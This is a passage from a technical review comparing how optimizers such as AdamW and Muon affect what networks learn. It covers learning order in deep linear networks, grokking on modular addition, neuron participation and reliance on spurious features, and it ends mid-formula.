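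A bound may still allow many solutions. In the two-weight model with λ = 1, AdamW's bound allows every solution between (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). Muon's allows every solution between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), because the operator norm of a single row of weights is its ordinary length. The two optimizers therefore share most of their allowed solutions. With λ = 0.1, a value that Dragutinović and colleagues used for Muon in one experiment, the bound is 10, and AdamW's version would let the model give any answer from −10 to 10 on the input (0, 1). *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about networks, where the set of solutions within an optimizer's bound contains every point where that optimizer can settle but may contain many others.

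Even choosing the smallest operator norm would not always single out one solution. If the data require only that the top-left entry of a 2 × 2 matrix equal 1, a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and c has operator norm 1, the smallest possible, for every c between −1 and 1. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) raise this problem and two others: results about implicit bias describe the end of training, though engineers often stop earlier, and these results do not directly show how well a solution generalizes.

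### The order of learning

Two optimizers that would eventually reach the same solution can still learn its parts in a different order. Muon's update rule has a direct effect on this order. Let G be the gradient for a weight matrix W, averaged over recent steps. One can write G as U S Vᵀ, where U and V hold its perpendicular output and input directions and S holds its singular values. Muon drops S:

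W ← W − η U Vᵀ.

Muon replaces every nonzero singular value of the update with 1. If the gradient G has singular values 9 and 1, gradient descent moves the weights nine times as far in the first direction as in the second, while Muon moves them equally far in both. Computing this exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. Theorists usually study spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon that uses the exact result and does not average over past steps.

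Researchers can compare the two methods exactly on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinearity, such as a ReLU, in between. A single matrix can compute anything such a network can, but training the network is more complicated because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the others. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how gradient descent trains a network with two weight matrices.

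Their analysis splits the task into components. Each component links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the data. Let σ be the amount of a component that the network has learned, which starts near 0 and ends at s. Under gradient descent it changes at the rate

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

Each component grows at a rate proportional to σ, so it stays close to zero for a long time and then rises steeply. The time this takes is proportional to 1/s, apart from a factor that varies slowly with s, so the network learns strong components first. Between one component and the next, the loss hardly changes because the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss is not at a minimum. Learning components in this order is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn strong or simple patterns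 first and add complexity later.

Spectral gradient descent ignores the strengths. Vasudeva and colleagues derived its behaviour, and Dragutinović and colleagues proved a version for the same two-matrix network. Each matrix's share of a component grows at a constant rate, so after time t the product of the two shares is t². The component stops growing when it reaches its full strength:

σ(t) = min(t², s).

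All components grow together, and each is complete at t = √s, so the weakest finishes first.

Under the 1/s rule, gradient descent takes about nine times as long to learn a component of strength 1 as one of strength 9. Spectral gradient descent takes three times as long to learn the stronger component as the weaker one. The table gives exact times from the two formulas, assuming that gradient descent starts at σ = 0.001 and that a component counts as learned at 99%.

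| Method | First component learned | State of the other component then | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Strong one, at t = 0.76 | 0.5% learned | t = 5.75 |
| Spectral gradient descent | Weak one, at t = 1 | 11% learned | t = 3 |

The two rows can be compared by the order in which components are learned, but the times are not directly comparable because a learning rate means something different for each method. If both runs stopped after learning their first component, the network trained with gradient descent would almost ignore the weak pattern, while the other would have learned equal amounts of both patterns.

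The theorems assume that the inputs are rescaled to be uncorrelated and equally variable, that the starting weights are tiny, and that the weights already line up with the components. Under gradient descent, small weights tend to line up on their own early in training. Dragutinović and colleagues note that this does not happen under spectral gradient descent in a simplified attention model, so the assumption may be less safe there. Their theory for that model gives a similar result, in which gradient descent learns attention heads one at a time and spectral gradient descent learns them all together.

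Simulations suggest that the pattern still holds when the assumptions are loosened somewhat. Saxe and colleagues found that a small nonlinear network followed their curves reasonably well, though they warned that this probably depends on the task. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Muon with momentum also learned components at similar rates in a linear model, including when they used a limited sample of data. Dragutinović and colleagues saw one side effect that the formula leaves out. After spectral gradient descent has learned a component, it scales the tiny remaining errors up to full-sized steps, so the component oscillates around its final value.

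In these linear models, both methods end with the same function. Vasudeva and colleagues show this for a single weight matrix that sorts inputs into classes. In one example, three classes make up 50, 30 and 20% of the data. Gradient descent learns the component for the most common class about 1.9 times as fast as the one for the rarest, while spectral gradient descent learns both at the same rate. The final weights are the same, but if training stops early, spectral gradient descent has a lower loss on the class where the model does worst.

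Order can affect the result of real training for the same reason, since engineers rarely train until the network stops changing. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, measures how long a run takes to reach a fixed loss. Order could also matter in a fully trained network if several patterns predict the same answer. The pattern the network learns first reduces the error, which weakens the gradient for learning the others. The linear theory does not cover this case, because each of its components explains a separate part of the output. However, researchers have tested this case in experiments with competing features.

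### Efficiency under weight decay

Weight decay can also change which mechanism a network uses long after it has fitted the training data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use this to explain grokking in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its loss by raising its logits, which makes its answers more confident. That takes larger weights, but weight decay shrinks them. If two circuits both answer the training questions, training should come to favour the more efficient one, which Varma and colleagues define as the one that produces larger logits for the same weight norm.

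In one account, a memorizing circuit forms first because it is quick to learn. A generalizing circuit forms more slowly but needs smaller weights to produce the same logits. As the generalizing circuit grows, the network can shrink the memorizing one while keeping its logits high, and accuracy on held-out questions rises.

Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation that represented each of the two circuits as a fixed lookup table, so training could change only how strongly each table contributed. The simulation reproduced grokking when the generalizing table was slower to learn but more efficient than the other. The generalizing table never became dominant when it was the less efficient of the two. The network generalized without delay when both tables were equally quick to learn.

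The generalizing circuit should be more efficient only if there is enough training data. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights to store each new training question. The generalizing circuit needs no change, because it does the addition and already gives the right answer. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Below that size, the memorizing circuit is more efficient, and the network should not grok. The theory also implies that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

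The researchers tested these ideas mainly on one-layer transformers trained with AdamW to add modulo 113. They measured the memorizing circuit alone by training networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. To measure the generalizing circuit, they used large training sets and kept only networks in which the trigonometric mechanism produced more than 95% of the logits' size. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the generalizing ones did not. Efficiency also varied considerably between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

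Varma and colleagues also used the theory to predict two effects that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. To test the first, ungrokking, they trained a network on all the questions until it was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on held-out questions fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Forgetting caused by new material could not explain the drop, because the network had already seen everything in the subset. The threshold size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried.

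The second effect is semi-grokking, in which the network improves late in training but only to a middling score. Near the critical size, where the two circuits are evenly matched, the theory allows training either to settle on one circuit or to keep a mixture of both, and a mixture should produce semi-grokking. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible questions, and at least six clearly semi-grokked. One of these ended at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at middling scores for millions of passes through the data before they generalized fully.

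These results are strong evidence that efficiency matters, particularly because the researchers predicted ungrokking before they looked for it. But as in ordinary grokking, the change of algorithm is obvious from the held-out score, so the results support premise 2 but not premise 3.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, used the same idea to predict how long grokking takes. In their theory, the number of steps between memorizing and generalizing is proportional to

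(1/ηλ) × ln(N₁/N₂),

where N₁ is the squared weight norm when the network has memorized its training data and N₂ is the squared norm after it has grokked. In 293 training runs, the delay shortened as the learning rate or the weight decay increased, much as the formula predicts. The measured ratio N₁/N₂ ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With ηλ = 0.001, that corresponds to delays of roughly 2,000 to 3,400 steps if the constant of proportionality is 1. Together with the ungrokking result, this suggests that the amount of training data determines which circuit wins, while stronger weight decay mainly makes it win sooner. The optimizer mattered too, since SGD failed to grok at settings where AdamW did so reliably.

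The efficiency account has gaps. Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that in those cases the implicit bias of gradient descent has an effect similar to that of weight decay. Their explanation also relies on two well-separated groups of circuits, one quick and inefficient and the other slow and efficient. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably span a range of speeds and efficiencies.

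The theory treats weight decay as a penalty on the L2 norm, but the experiments that tested it used AdamW, whose decoupled decay is not equivalent to such a penalty. Xie and Li link AdamW's decay to the max-norm. The most efficient solution can depend on the norm. In the two-weight model, (0.8, 0.4) produces the required output with the smallest L2 norm and (2/3, 2/3) with the smallest max-norm. In principle, changing the optimizer could therefore change which circuit is most efficient, even with the same data and strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues did not test this, because they used AdamW throughout.

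### Different weights, same algorithm

An optimizer can be more likely to reach one set of weights than another even when both implement the same algorithm. Renumbering the neurons in a layer, for example, changes the weights but not the calculation.

Some changes of this kind even alter the norm. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight of 4 and one outgoing weight of 1. Halving the first and doubling the second makes both weights 2 and leaves the output unchanged for every input, but the squared L2 norm falls from 17 to 8 and the max-norm falls from 4 to 2. A limit of 3 on the size of each weight would rule out the original pair but allow the new one.

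The same caution applies to measurements on larger networks. As background to theorems about which solutions low-loss paths can connect, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with AdamW and Muon and compared the singular values of their weight matrices. AdamW produced a few unusually large singular values, while Muon produced more concentrated ones. Renumbering neurons doesn't change singular values, so it can't explain this difference. The two optimizers therefore produced weights that differ in more than neuron order, but singular values don't show what steps a network follows.

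Varma and colleagues suggest that, in networks trained on modular addition, some frequencies make the trigonometric mechanism more efficient than others, and that a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it finds. If they are right, a new optimizer could change the frequencies that networks tend to use, which would change the circuit but not the algorithm.

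## Faster training on modular addition: same algorithm, different circuit?

Modular addition is the best place to start testing premise 2, the claim that interventions chosen to speed up training change which mechanism a network learns, because researchers know what the finished mechanism looks like and a training run takes minutes. Several published methods make small networks grok sooner, but most of the papers proposing them report only the timing, and they don't all define "sooner" the same way.

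### Reaching the threshold and staying there

The usual measure of training speed is the first crossing, when accuracy on held-out questions first reaches a threshold such as 95%. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) uses it to compare Muon with AdamW on modular arithmetic and a few similar tasks, but does not examine the circuits. On average, the transformers crossed 95% after 103 epochs (passes through the training data) with Muon and 153 with AdamW.

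A network can cross the threshold and then fall back. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, therefore also recorded the time to a stable grok, the step from which accuracy stays at 95% or more for the rest of the run. Wang trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97, using 40% of the possible questions. After its usual five rounds of matrix calculation, Muon multiplies the update by a fixed factor that depends on the matrix's shape. Wang tried leaving out the factor, and also cutting the five rounds to one to save compute. These are the averages over eight seeds:

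| Optimizer | First crossing (step) | Stable grok (step) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,388 | 4,932 |
| Muon, five rounds | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| Muon, five rounds, no shape factor | 1,630 | 1,630 |
| Muon, one round, no shape factor | **1,395** | 3,800 |

The one-round version reached its first crossing fastest. But in six of the eight seeds its accuracy later collapsed, in some cases to between 23% and 38%, and its stable grok came more than 2,000 steps after ordinary Muon's. At about a third of this learning rate, though, one round was stable and faster than five.

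Stable times can also mislead, because a single late dip can move one by thousands of steps. In a separate sweep with four seeds, ordinary Muon at the same learning rate first crossed the threshold at step 1,856 on average but was stable only from step 4,744. Muon's advantage also depended on the task. On subtraction, Muon took 8,925 steps to cross the threshold, while AdamW took 5,850. Wang eliminated most of that gap by removing the shape factor.

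The choice of measure matters even more for Go-Muon, a variant that adjusts Muon's update using statistics about each layer's inputs and gradients. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (Che, 2026) defines grokking as at least 99% accuracy on five evaluations in a row, ten updates apart. By that definition, Go-Muon grokked addition modulo 107 at update 220 and Muon at update 4,520. For modulus 103, the figures were 290 and 2,320. However, the Go-Muon network trained on modulus 107 later fell below 99%, as late as update 4,470, and recovered at update 4,480. By Wang's stricter standard, its twentyfold lead over Muon almost disappears.

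Che used one seed for each modulus, which is risky on this kind of task. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), changing the hardware or the order in which it added numbers switched individual seeds between grokking and not grokking, but did not detectably change the average rate of grokking.

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, changed the settings partway through training. The method monitors how far apart a network places questions with different answers, relative to the spread among questions with the same answer. When this ratio reached 2.5 times its earlier value, Golwala temporarily raised either the learning rate fivefold or the weight decay threefold. Over three seeds, the average time to grok fell from 5,567 steps to 4,900 with the higher learning rate and 5,000 with the higher weight decay. Stopping training 200 steps after the signal saved 18.6% of the steps on average, but held-out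 accuracy at the stopping point ranged from 7.1% to 99.3%.

Neither Che nor Golwala inspected the circuits. Golwala's ratio measures only how well the network separates the answers internally, which both a Clock and a Pizza can do.

### A flatter spectrum under Muon

Wang examined the networks' internals and found two differences between the optimizers at the point of grokking. One was the largest singular value, which was 5.5 in the networks trained with Muon and 15.9 in those trained with AdamW. Muon's lower value is unsurprising, since Muon limits how far each update can stretch an input, and the difference doesn't show that the networks compute differently.

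The second difference is in the embedding, the table of vectors that represents the numbers from 0 to 96. Wang split it into the 48 frequencies available for this modulus. In the AdamW networks, a few frequencies held much of the power, as expected if the networks placed the numbers on a few circles, whereas in the Muon networks the frequencies had almost equal power.

Wang summarized each spectrum with an inverse participation ratio, which is usually the sum of the squared shares of power at each frequency. A perfectly even spectrum would score 1/48, or 0.021. Muon scored 0.022. AdamW scored 0.085, about what 12 equally strong frequencies would give. The one-round version of Muon scored 0.069, so cutting four rounds to save compute moved the score most of the way to AdamW's.

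The embedding's random starting values also have a flat spectrum on average, so Wang checked whether Muon had left the embedding close to them. Wang divided the size of the change in the embedding by its original size and got 0.994 for Muon and 0.996 for AdamW. Wang concluded that Muon had reached a "genuinely different, lower-norm solution".

This control is weaker than it looks because a ratio of 0.994 doesn't show whether Muon's embedding acquired a new structure or kept a small copy of the old one. Replacing the embedding with an unrelated one of the original size would give a ratio of about 1.41. But if weight decay shrank the random embedding almost to zero without changing its pattern, the ratio would also be close to 1, and the spectrum would stay flat.

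A network could add correctly with either kind of embedding. The embedding places 97 numbers in a space of 128 dimensions, so the next matrix can turn even random vectors into circles. The Muon networks may therefore pick out a few frequencies in that matrix, one step later than the AdamW networks do. Wang warns that the averaged spectrum is only a coarse substitute for examining individual neurons. Wang trained the embedding with AdamW in every run, so any effect of Muon on it must have come through the other weights.

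### Making every neuron learn equally

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the circuit's size, then checked whether the algorithm stayed the same. Most of their networks add modulo 31, have two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and use no attention. The standard training rule was Adam with coupled weight decay, which adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it.

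They use "credit" to mean the learning signal that a neuron receives. For neuron j, this is the gradient g_j of its incoming weights, and the length ‖g_j‖ measures its strength. Credit equalization moves each length towards the layer's average length, ḡ, and keeps the direction:

new g_j = (g_j / ‖g_j‖) × ((1 − β)‖g_j‖ + β ḡ).

The setting β runs from 0, which leaves the gradients unchanged, to 1, which makes them all the same length. If two neurons have gradients of length 3 and 1, β = 0.5 changes the lengths to 2.5 and 1.5, and β = 1 makes both 2. Sager and colleagues applied this only to the first hidden layer.

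To measure the circuit, they took the length a_j of each neuron's outgoing weights, since a neuron with tiny outgoing weights hardly affects the answer. They combined the lengths for all n neurons into a participation ratio:

PR = (Σ a_j)² / (n Σ a_j²).

Multiplying PR by n gives an effective number of neurons. Four neurons with lengths 1, 1, 1 and 1 count as four. With lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 they count as two, and with 3, 1, 0 and 0 they count as 1.6.

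Under the standard rule, the effective number of neurons was about 154 out of 256, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weight vectors less than a tenth of the average length. Full equalization raised the effective number to 254. This increase was far larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of about five neurons under the standard rule.

Training loss and the overall size of the weights stayed within a few percent, but held-out accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, which an engineer might notice. The effect also occurred without a loss of accuracy, so held-out accuracy would not always reveal it. With 2,048 neurons per layer, both kinds of network reached 99.8%, while the effective numbers were 332 and 2,046. On multiplication, both reached 99.9%, with participation ratios of 0.43 and 0.99.

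Rescaling a ReLU neuron can change its outgoing weights without changing the network's output, so Sager and colleagues repeated the measurement in two other ways. When they weighted each neuron by its typical activation, the participation ratio was 0.34 before equalization and 0.81 after. When they removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on the correct answer's logit, the ratio was 0.42 before and 0.80 after.

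The circuit under the standard rule shrank while the network was grokking. Participation was at least 0.997 when the network had just fitted its training questions, and had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time held-out accuracy reached 95%. Switching a grokked network to full equalization reversed the shrinkage, raising participation above 0.95 within 300 epochs while accuracy stayed above 98%.

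### Checking the algorithm

Sager and colleagues found the same Fourier-based algorithm in every network that grokked on addition. In both the standard and the equalized networks, keeping the strongest input frequencies preserved more accuracy than keeping random ones. They also fitted the logits with a sum of waves in a + b − c, the form the Clock produces. For both kinds of network, the fitted formula alone gave the correct answer to every held-out question. Adding the Pizza's formula explained at most 0.12% more of the variance. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, compared with the 0.17 that Zhong and colleagues found in a Pizza.

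The logits of two networks trained with the standard rule but different seeds had a correlation of 0.446. The correlations between networks trained with different rules ranged from 0.427 to 0.467. On this measure, changing the rule made about as much difference as changing the seed.

The formula explained 57% of the variance in the standard networks' logits and only 42% in the equalized ones. The unexplained part had a correlation of just 0.235 between seeds, so there is little sign of a second method that the networks share. Both kinds of network use the "same algorithm" in the sense that they combine waves in the same way, but the equalized networks depended on more frequencies. When the researchers kept only the six strongest frequencies, the standard networks still answered 86% of questions correctly and the equalized ones 69%.

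### Why neurons fall out of use

This happens because Adam adds coupled decay to the gradient and then divides the sum by its recent size, so even a small sum produces a full-sized step. For a weight of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.001, the decay term is 0.0001. If the gradient is 0.001, the decay is only a tenth as large as the gradient. If the gradient is 0.00001, the decay is ten times as large, and Adam takes a full-sized step that mostly shrinks the weight. Neurons that receive small gradients therefore lose their weights. As a neuron's outgoing weights shrink, the gradient it receives also shrinks, which makes the decay even larger by comparison.

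To test this, Sager and colleagues rescaled each neuron's decay without changing its gradient. This raised participation to 0.993, the same as full equalization. When they instead equalized the gradient and scaled the decay by the same factor, participation stayed at 0.574. Participation therefore depends on a neuron's credit relative to the part of its update that does not come from the gradient.

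The correction also has to apply to each neuron separately. When groups of eight or more neurons shared one scaling factor, participation stayed near 0.60. It rose to 0.70 for groups of four and 0.75 for pairs, and reached 0.99 only when every neuron had its own factor.

The same condition applies to two other ways neurons can fall out of use. In the first, the tiny stabilizing constant in Adam's formula outweighs very small gradients, which can happen late in training. The second is weight decay on a trainable multiplier attached to each neuron. In both cases, rescaling the competing term separately for each neuron brought nearly all the neurons back into use.

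AdamW applies its decay separately from the gradient, so this competition is usually absent. The same small network trained with AdamW had a participation of 0.91 with no intervention and 0.96 with equalization. In a standard transformer that adds modulo 113, participation was 0.955 in both cases. The large effect is therefore mostly specific to Adam with coupled decay, which engineers don't usually use to train language models today.

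Even the difference in circuit size between Adam and AdamW depends on how size is measured. The researchers pruned the networks by repeatedly removing the neuron whose absence did the least harm, and stopped just before accuracy fell below 95%. The Adam networks kept 70 neurons on average and the AdamW networks kept 77, despite the large difference in participation. AdamW spread the weights over more neurons, but its networks didn't need many more of them. Equalized Adam networks kept 155, so equalization made the circuit larger by both measures.

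Sager and colleagues tested whether the condition holds outside arithmetic by training a 30-million-parameter language model on short children's stories. With Adam and coupled decay, 24% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers were nearly unused. Balancing each neuron's decay against its gradient cut that to 1.3% and lowered the validation loss slightly, from 1.378 to 1.367. AdamW left 0.9% nearly unused and reached an even lower loss of 1.330. The result supports their account of why neurons become nearly unused, but they did not trace any algorithm in the language model.

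### Eight other optimizers

Credit equalization is a research tool that nobody adopted for speed. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, it lengthened the grokking delay from 500 to 900 epochs. The more direct test of premise 2 comes from Sager and colleagues, who replaced Adam with eight other optimizers, several of them designed for faster training. The delay below is the number of epochs between fitting the training questions and reaching 95% accuracy on held-out ones.

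| Optimizer | Grokking delay (epochs) | Final held-out accuracy | Effective neurons (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 500–650 | 96.7% | 157 |
| Lion | 650–700 | 98.5% | 137 |
| RMSProp | 1,200–1,350 | 99.2% | 120 |
| Adafactor | 1,200–1,350 | 99.1% | 133 |
| Adam (standard rule) | 1,300–1,550 | 99.8% | 152 |
| LAMB | 2,150–2,400 | 99.5% | 139 |
| Nero | 4,450–7,000 | 98.5% | 252 |
| Muon | 7,450–7,800 | 99.9% | 134 |
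| Shampoo | 12,200–13,100 | 98.6% | 142 |

Excluding Nero, the network took about twenty times as long to grok with the slowest optimizer as with the fastest, but the effective number of neurons varied only from 120 to 157 and showed no clear trend with speed. The network learned the same Fourier algorithm with all of these optimizers. This is good evidence against premise 2 for this network and this form of decay.

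Nero is the exception. Unlike the others, it normalizes each neuron's gradient separately and uses no weight decay. Sager and colleagues emphasize the normalization, but they also ran Adam-mini, which normalizes each neuron's update separately, with coupled decay. Its participation was 0.586, about the same as Adam's. The absence of decay is therefore just as plausible an explanation for Nero's more spread-out circuit, and the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

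A fast learning rule can also produce a circuit spread across many neurons. Deep feedback control replaces the usual gradient with signals from a controller that steers the network's output towards the target. Networks trained this way grokked after a delay of only 520 to 610 epochs and used about 235 effective neurons.

### What the size of a circuit changes

Two networks that add equally well by the same algorithm can still respond differently when someone damages, compresses or retrains them. Sager and colleagues compared the standard networks with the equalized ones on all three:

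| Test | Standard | Equalized |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy while deleting 0 to 80% of neurons at random | 67% | 77% |
| Neurons deleted, most harmful first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication afterwards | 1,800 | 1,940 |

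The equalized networks withstood damage better because they depended less on any one neuron, while the standard networks were easier to compress because many of their neurons did almost nothing. This difference also affects what an interpretability researcher would find, since pruning is a common way to isolate a circuit. At a width of 2,048 neurons, pruning in order of size, smallest first, left a circuit of 143 neurons in the standard network and 1,692 in the equalized one, although both had started at 99.8% accuracy.

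Spare neurons also explain about two thirds of the difference in retraining time between the standard and equalized networks. After training on addition, the standard networks learned subtraction in 652 epochs, compared with 1,410 from scratch. The equalized networks didn't benefit from the earlier training. When the researchers removed the nearly unused neurons from the standard networks before retraining, learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs.

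The advantage appeared only when the new task needed new combinations of the frequencies the network already used. Both kinds of network quickly learned tasks such as a + b + 7, which change only the last step. Multiplication uses a different arrangement of the numbers, and both kinds did worse on it than a fresh network, which needed 1,200 epochs.

### Two accounts of Muon

Wang's results suggest that Muon leads to a different solution from AdamW, but in Sager and colleagues' experiments, the Muon networks closely resemble the Adam ones. In those experiments, the correlation between the logits of a Muon network and an Adam network was 0.407, the same as between two Adam networks. The results on speed also conflict, as Muon grokked addition sooner than AdamW in Wang's experiments but about five times later than Adam in Sager and colleagues'.

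The settings probably explain much of the disagreement about speed. Sager and colleagues gave Muon the same learning rate and decay strength as Adam. They also used coupled decay and a simpler formula for the matrix calculation. Akhtar and colleagues had already found that Muon's performance drops more than AdamW's without tuning. The delay of 7,450 epochs is a fair result for Sager and colleagues' setup, but it is a poor guide to how fast Muon can learn when tuned.

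The disagreement about internals is partly one of vocabulary. When Wang describes the AdamW solution as concentrated, the meaning is that it uses few frequencies. When Sager and colleagues describe a circuit as concentrated, they mean that it uses few neurons. A network could use few frequencies and all of its neurons, or the reverse. The experiments also differ in other ways:

| | Wang | Sager and colleagues |
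|---|---|---|
| Network | One-layer transformer | Two hidden layers, no attention |
| Modulus | 97, with 48 frequencies | 31, with 15 frequencies |
| Compared Muon with | AdamW, decoupled decay | Adam, coupled decay |
| Embedding | Separate, always trained with AdamW | None |
| Main measurement | Frequencies in the embedding | Sizes of outgoing weights |

The smaller modulus limits how large a difference in frequencies can be. Sager and colleagues' Adam networks already needed about seven of the 15 frequencies to keep 95% of their accuracy, so a spectrum could not be much flatter than theirs.

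To settle the question, someone would have to apply both sets of measurements to the same networks. Wang's code recreates each network exactly from its seed, so the first step would take little work. A researcher could record which frequencies reach the ReLU neurons in the Muon networks, remove them one at a time and see how the answers change. If the answers depend on only a few frequencies, the Muon and AdamW networks use the same algorithm and differ in where the circles first appear. If they depend on dozens, the circuits differ more deeply, though the algorithm might still be the same. Fitting the logits with the Clock and Pizza formulas would help show whether it is.

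The next step would be to train Wang's transformer with each optimizer under both kinds of decay, tuning the learning rate each time and comparing networks only after their accuracy has stabilized. Training the embedding with Muon in some runs would show whether the flat spectrum depends on using AdamW for the embedding. Until someone runs these experiments, Wang's finding is evidence that the embeddings differ, but not that the networks learn different algorithms.

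Neuron use under Muon is also worth measuring in larger models. Sager and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Dewulf and colleagues that some neurons in large language models stay dead under Muon because their updates remain small. NorMuon, a 2025 variant of Muon, normalizes each neuron's updates separately to even out the updates.

### Changing the timing in other ways

Changing the activation function, the rule each neuron applies to its total input, can also change how soon a network groks, even with the same optimizer. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) found that on addition modulo 97, networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, grokked after an average delay of 45,600 steps, compared with 196,800 for ReLU. The advantage depended on the other settings. In a narrower configuration with a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay, networks with GELU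 grokked in none of five seeds, while those with ReLU grokked in two.

Weight decay had the largest effect on timing. In the GELU networks, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the average delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000. Raising it to 0.002 prevented the networks from fitting even their training questions.

Manir and Rupa then examined one grokked network of each type. The GELU network had taken 26,000 steps to grok and the ReLU network 80,000, but the five strongest frequencies in each held nearly the same share of the embedding's power, 74.7% and 75.6%. The networks shared two of those five frequencies. Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function changes how quickly a network reaches the solution but not which solution it reaches.

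That may be right, but one seed of each type is weak evidence, and a Clock and a Pizza can have equally concentrated embeddings. They also examined a transformer, in which the top five frequencies held 98.5% of the power. They trained the transformer with AdamW and the other two networks with SGD, so the difference could come from the optimizer or the architecture.

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, eliminated the long delay by making the starting weights smaller. Their networks memorized first and grokked later when the starting weights were large, but held-out accuracy rose steadily alongside training accuracy when they were small. Both kinds of network learned to add modulo 113 with neurons that each responded mainly to one frequency. The average inverse participation ratio per neuron was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the steadily trained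 ones. A neuron that combines the sine and cosine of a single frequency in equal parts would score 0.5.

They found a larger difference when they pruned the weights. They removed more and more of the smallest weights in each layer and calculated the average accuracy a over all levels of pruning. They then defined compressibility as

c = 1 / (1 − a),

so an average accuracy of 0.8 gives 5 and an average of 0.9 gives 10. Among steadily trained networks, smaller starting weights made the network more compressible in exchange for a higher training loss. Among grokked networks, the starting scale made no significant difference.

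In networks trained with ten times the weight decay and small starting weights, removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5%. But in these networks the inverse participation ratio had fallen by nearly a factor of ten, which means that the neurons were no longer each tuned to a single frequency. The conclusion that both kinds of network learn the same features therefore doesn't extend to the most compressible ones. In a second task, recognizing ordered and disordered states of a simulated magnet, both kinds again learned the same feature, but the trade-off between loss and compressibility did not appear.

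The trade-off on addition also disappeared when Manning-Coe and colleagues raised the batch size from 64 to 200. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun have changed batch size, among other settings, to save time. In these addition networks, compressibility did not correlate with test loss, so an engineer who compared batch sizes by test loss would not have seen that the encoding had changed.

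## What faster optimizers learn when several features predict the answer

A network can score well on held-out sums only if it adds correctly. Photographs and text, however, usually contain several cues to the right answer. If most waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water, a network can recognize them by the bird or by the background. The background is then a spurious feature, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings.

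Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to which cue a network uses. Suppose one network relies on the bird, another relies on the background, and the two cues agree in 99% of photographs. On test photographs from the same source, the networks' accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point.

The loss can be more revealing. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 1% instead of 50% on the exceptional photographs, its loss rises by about 3.9 on each of them, and its average loss rises by 0.039. That would be a large difference in the NanoGPT speedrun. But an engineer couldn't tell from the average where the extra loss came from, and slightly better predictions on the other 99% could cancel it. To find out which cue a network uses, researchers need test sets in which the cues predict different answers.

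### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues built such a test from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to every training image, in a position that depended on the digit, so a network could read the answer from either the handwriting or the pixel. They trained a small image classifier with SGD and with full Muon, tuning the learning rate for each, and scored it in four ways:

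| Test | Image | Answer counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Digit with its usual pixel | The digit, which the pixel also indicates |
| Digit only | Digit without a pixel | The digit |
| Conflict, scored by digit | Digit with another digit's pixel | The digit |
| Conflict, scored by pixel | The same images | The digit that the pixel indicates |

The conflicting images show which cue each network relied on more, which the ordinary test can't do. On these images, the SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel at the end of training, and the Muon network did the reverse. The SGD network still followed the digit more often after 100 passes through the data, ten times the original run. The Muon network also began to depend on the pixel sooner, since its digit-only score fell behind its ordinary score earlier in training.

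The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's last hidden layer, and the classifiers recovered both the digit and the pixel perfectly. Both networks therefore contained the same two features but differed in how heavily they weighted them. An interpretability researcher who checked only which features were present would have found no difference.

SGD reached a higher peak score than Muon on digits alone when the pixel was dim, but Muon's peak was higher when the pixel was bright. This fits the order of learning in deep linear networks, where gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same rate. The handwriting is a stronger pattern than a dim pixel but a weaker one than a bright pixel, so SGD favors the handwriting in the first case and the pixel in the second.

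To connect the theory with the test scores, Dragutinović and colleagues gave each feature i a hypothetical strength sᵢ that grows during training, and converted it into a share of the network's answers:

pᵢ = sᵢ × min(1 / largest value of sᵢ, 1 / (s₁ + s₂)).

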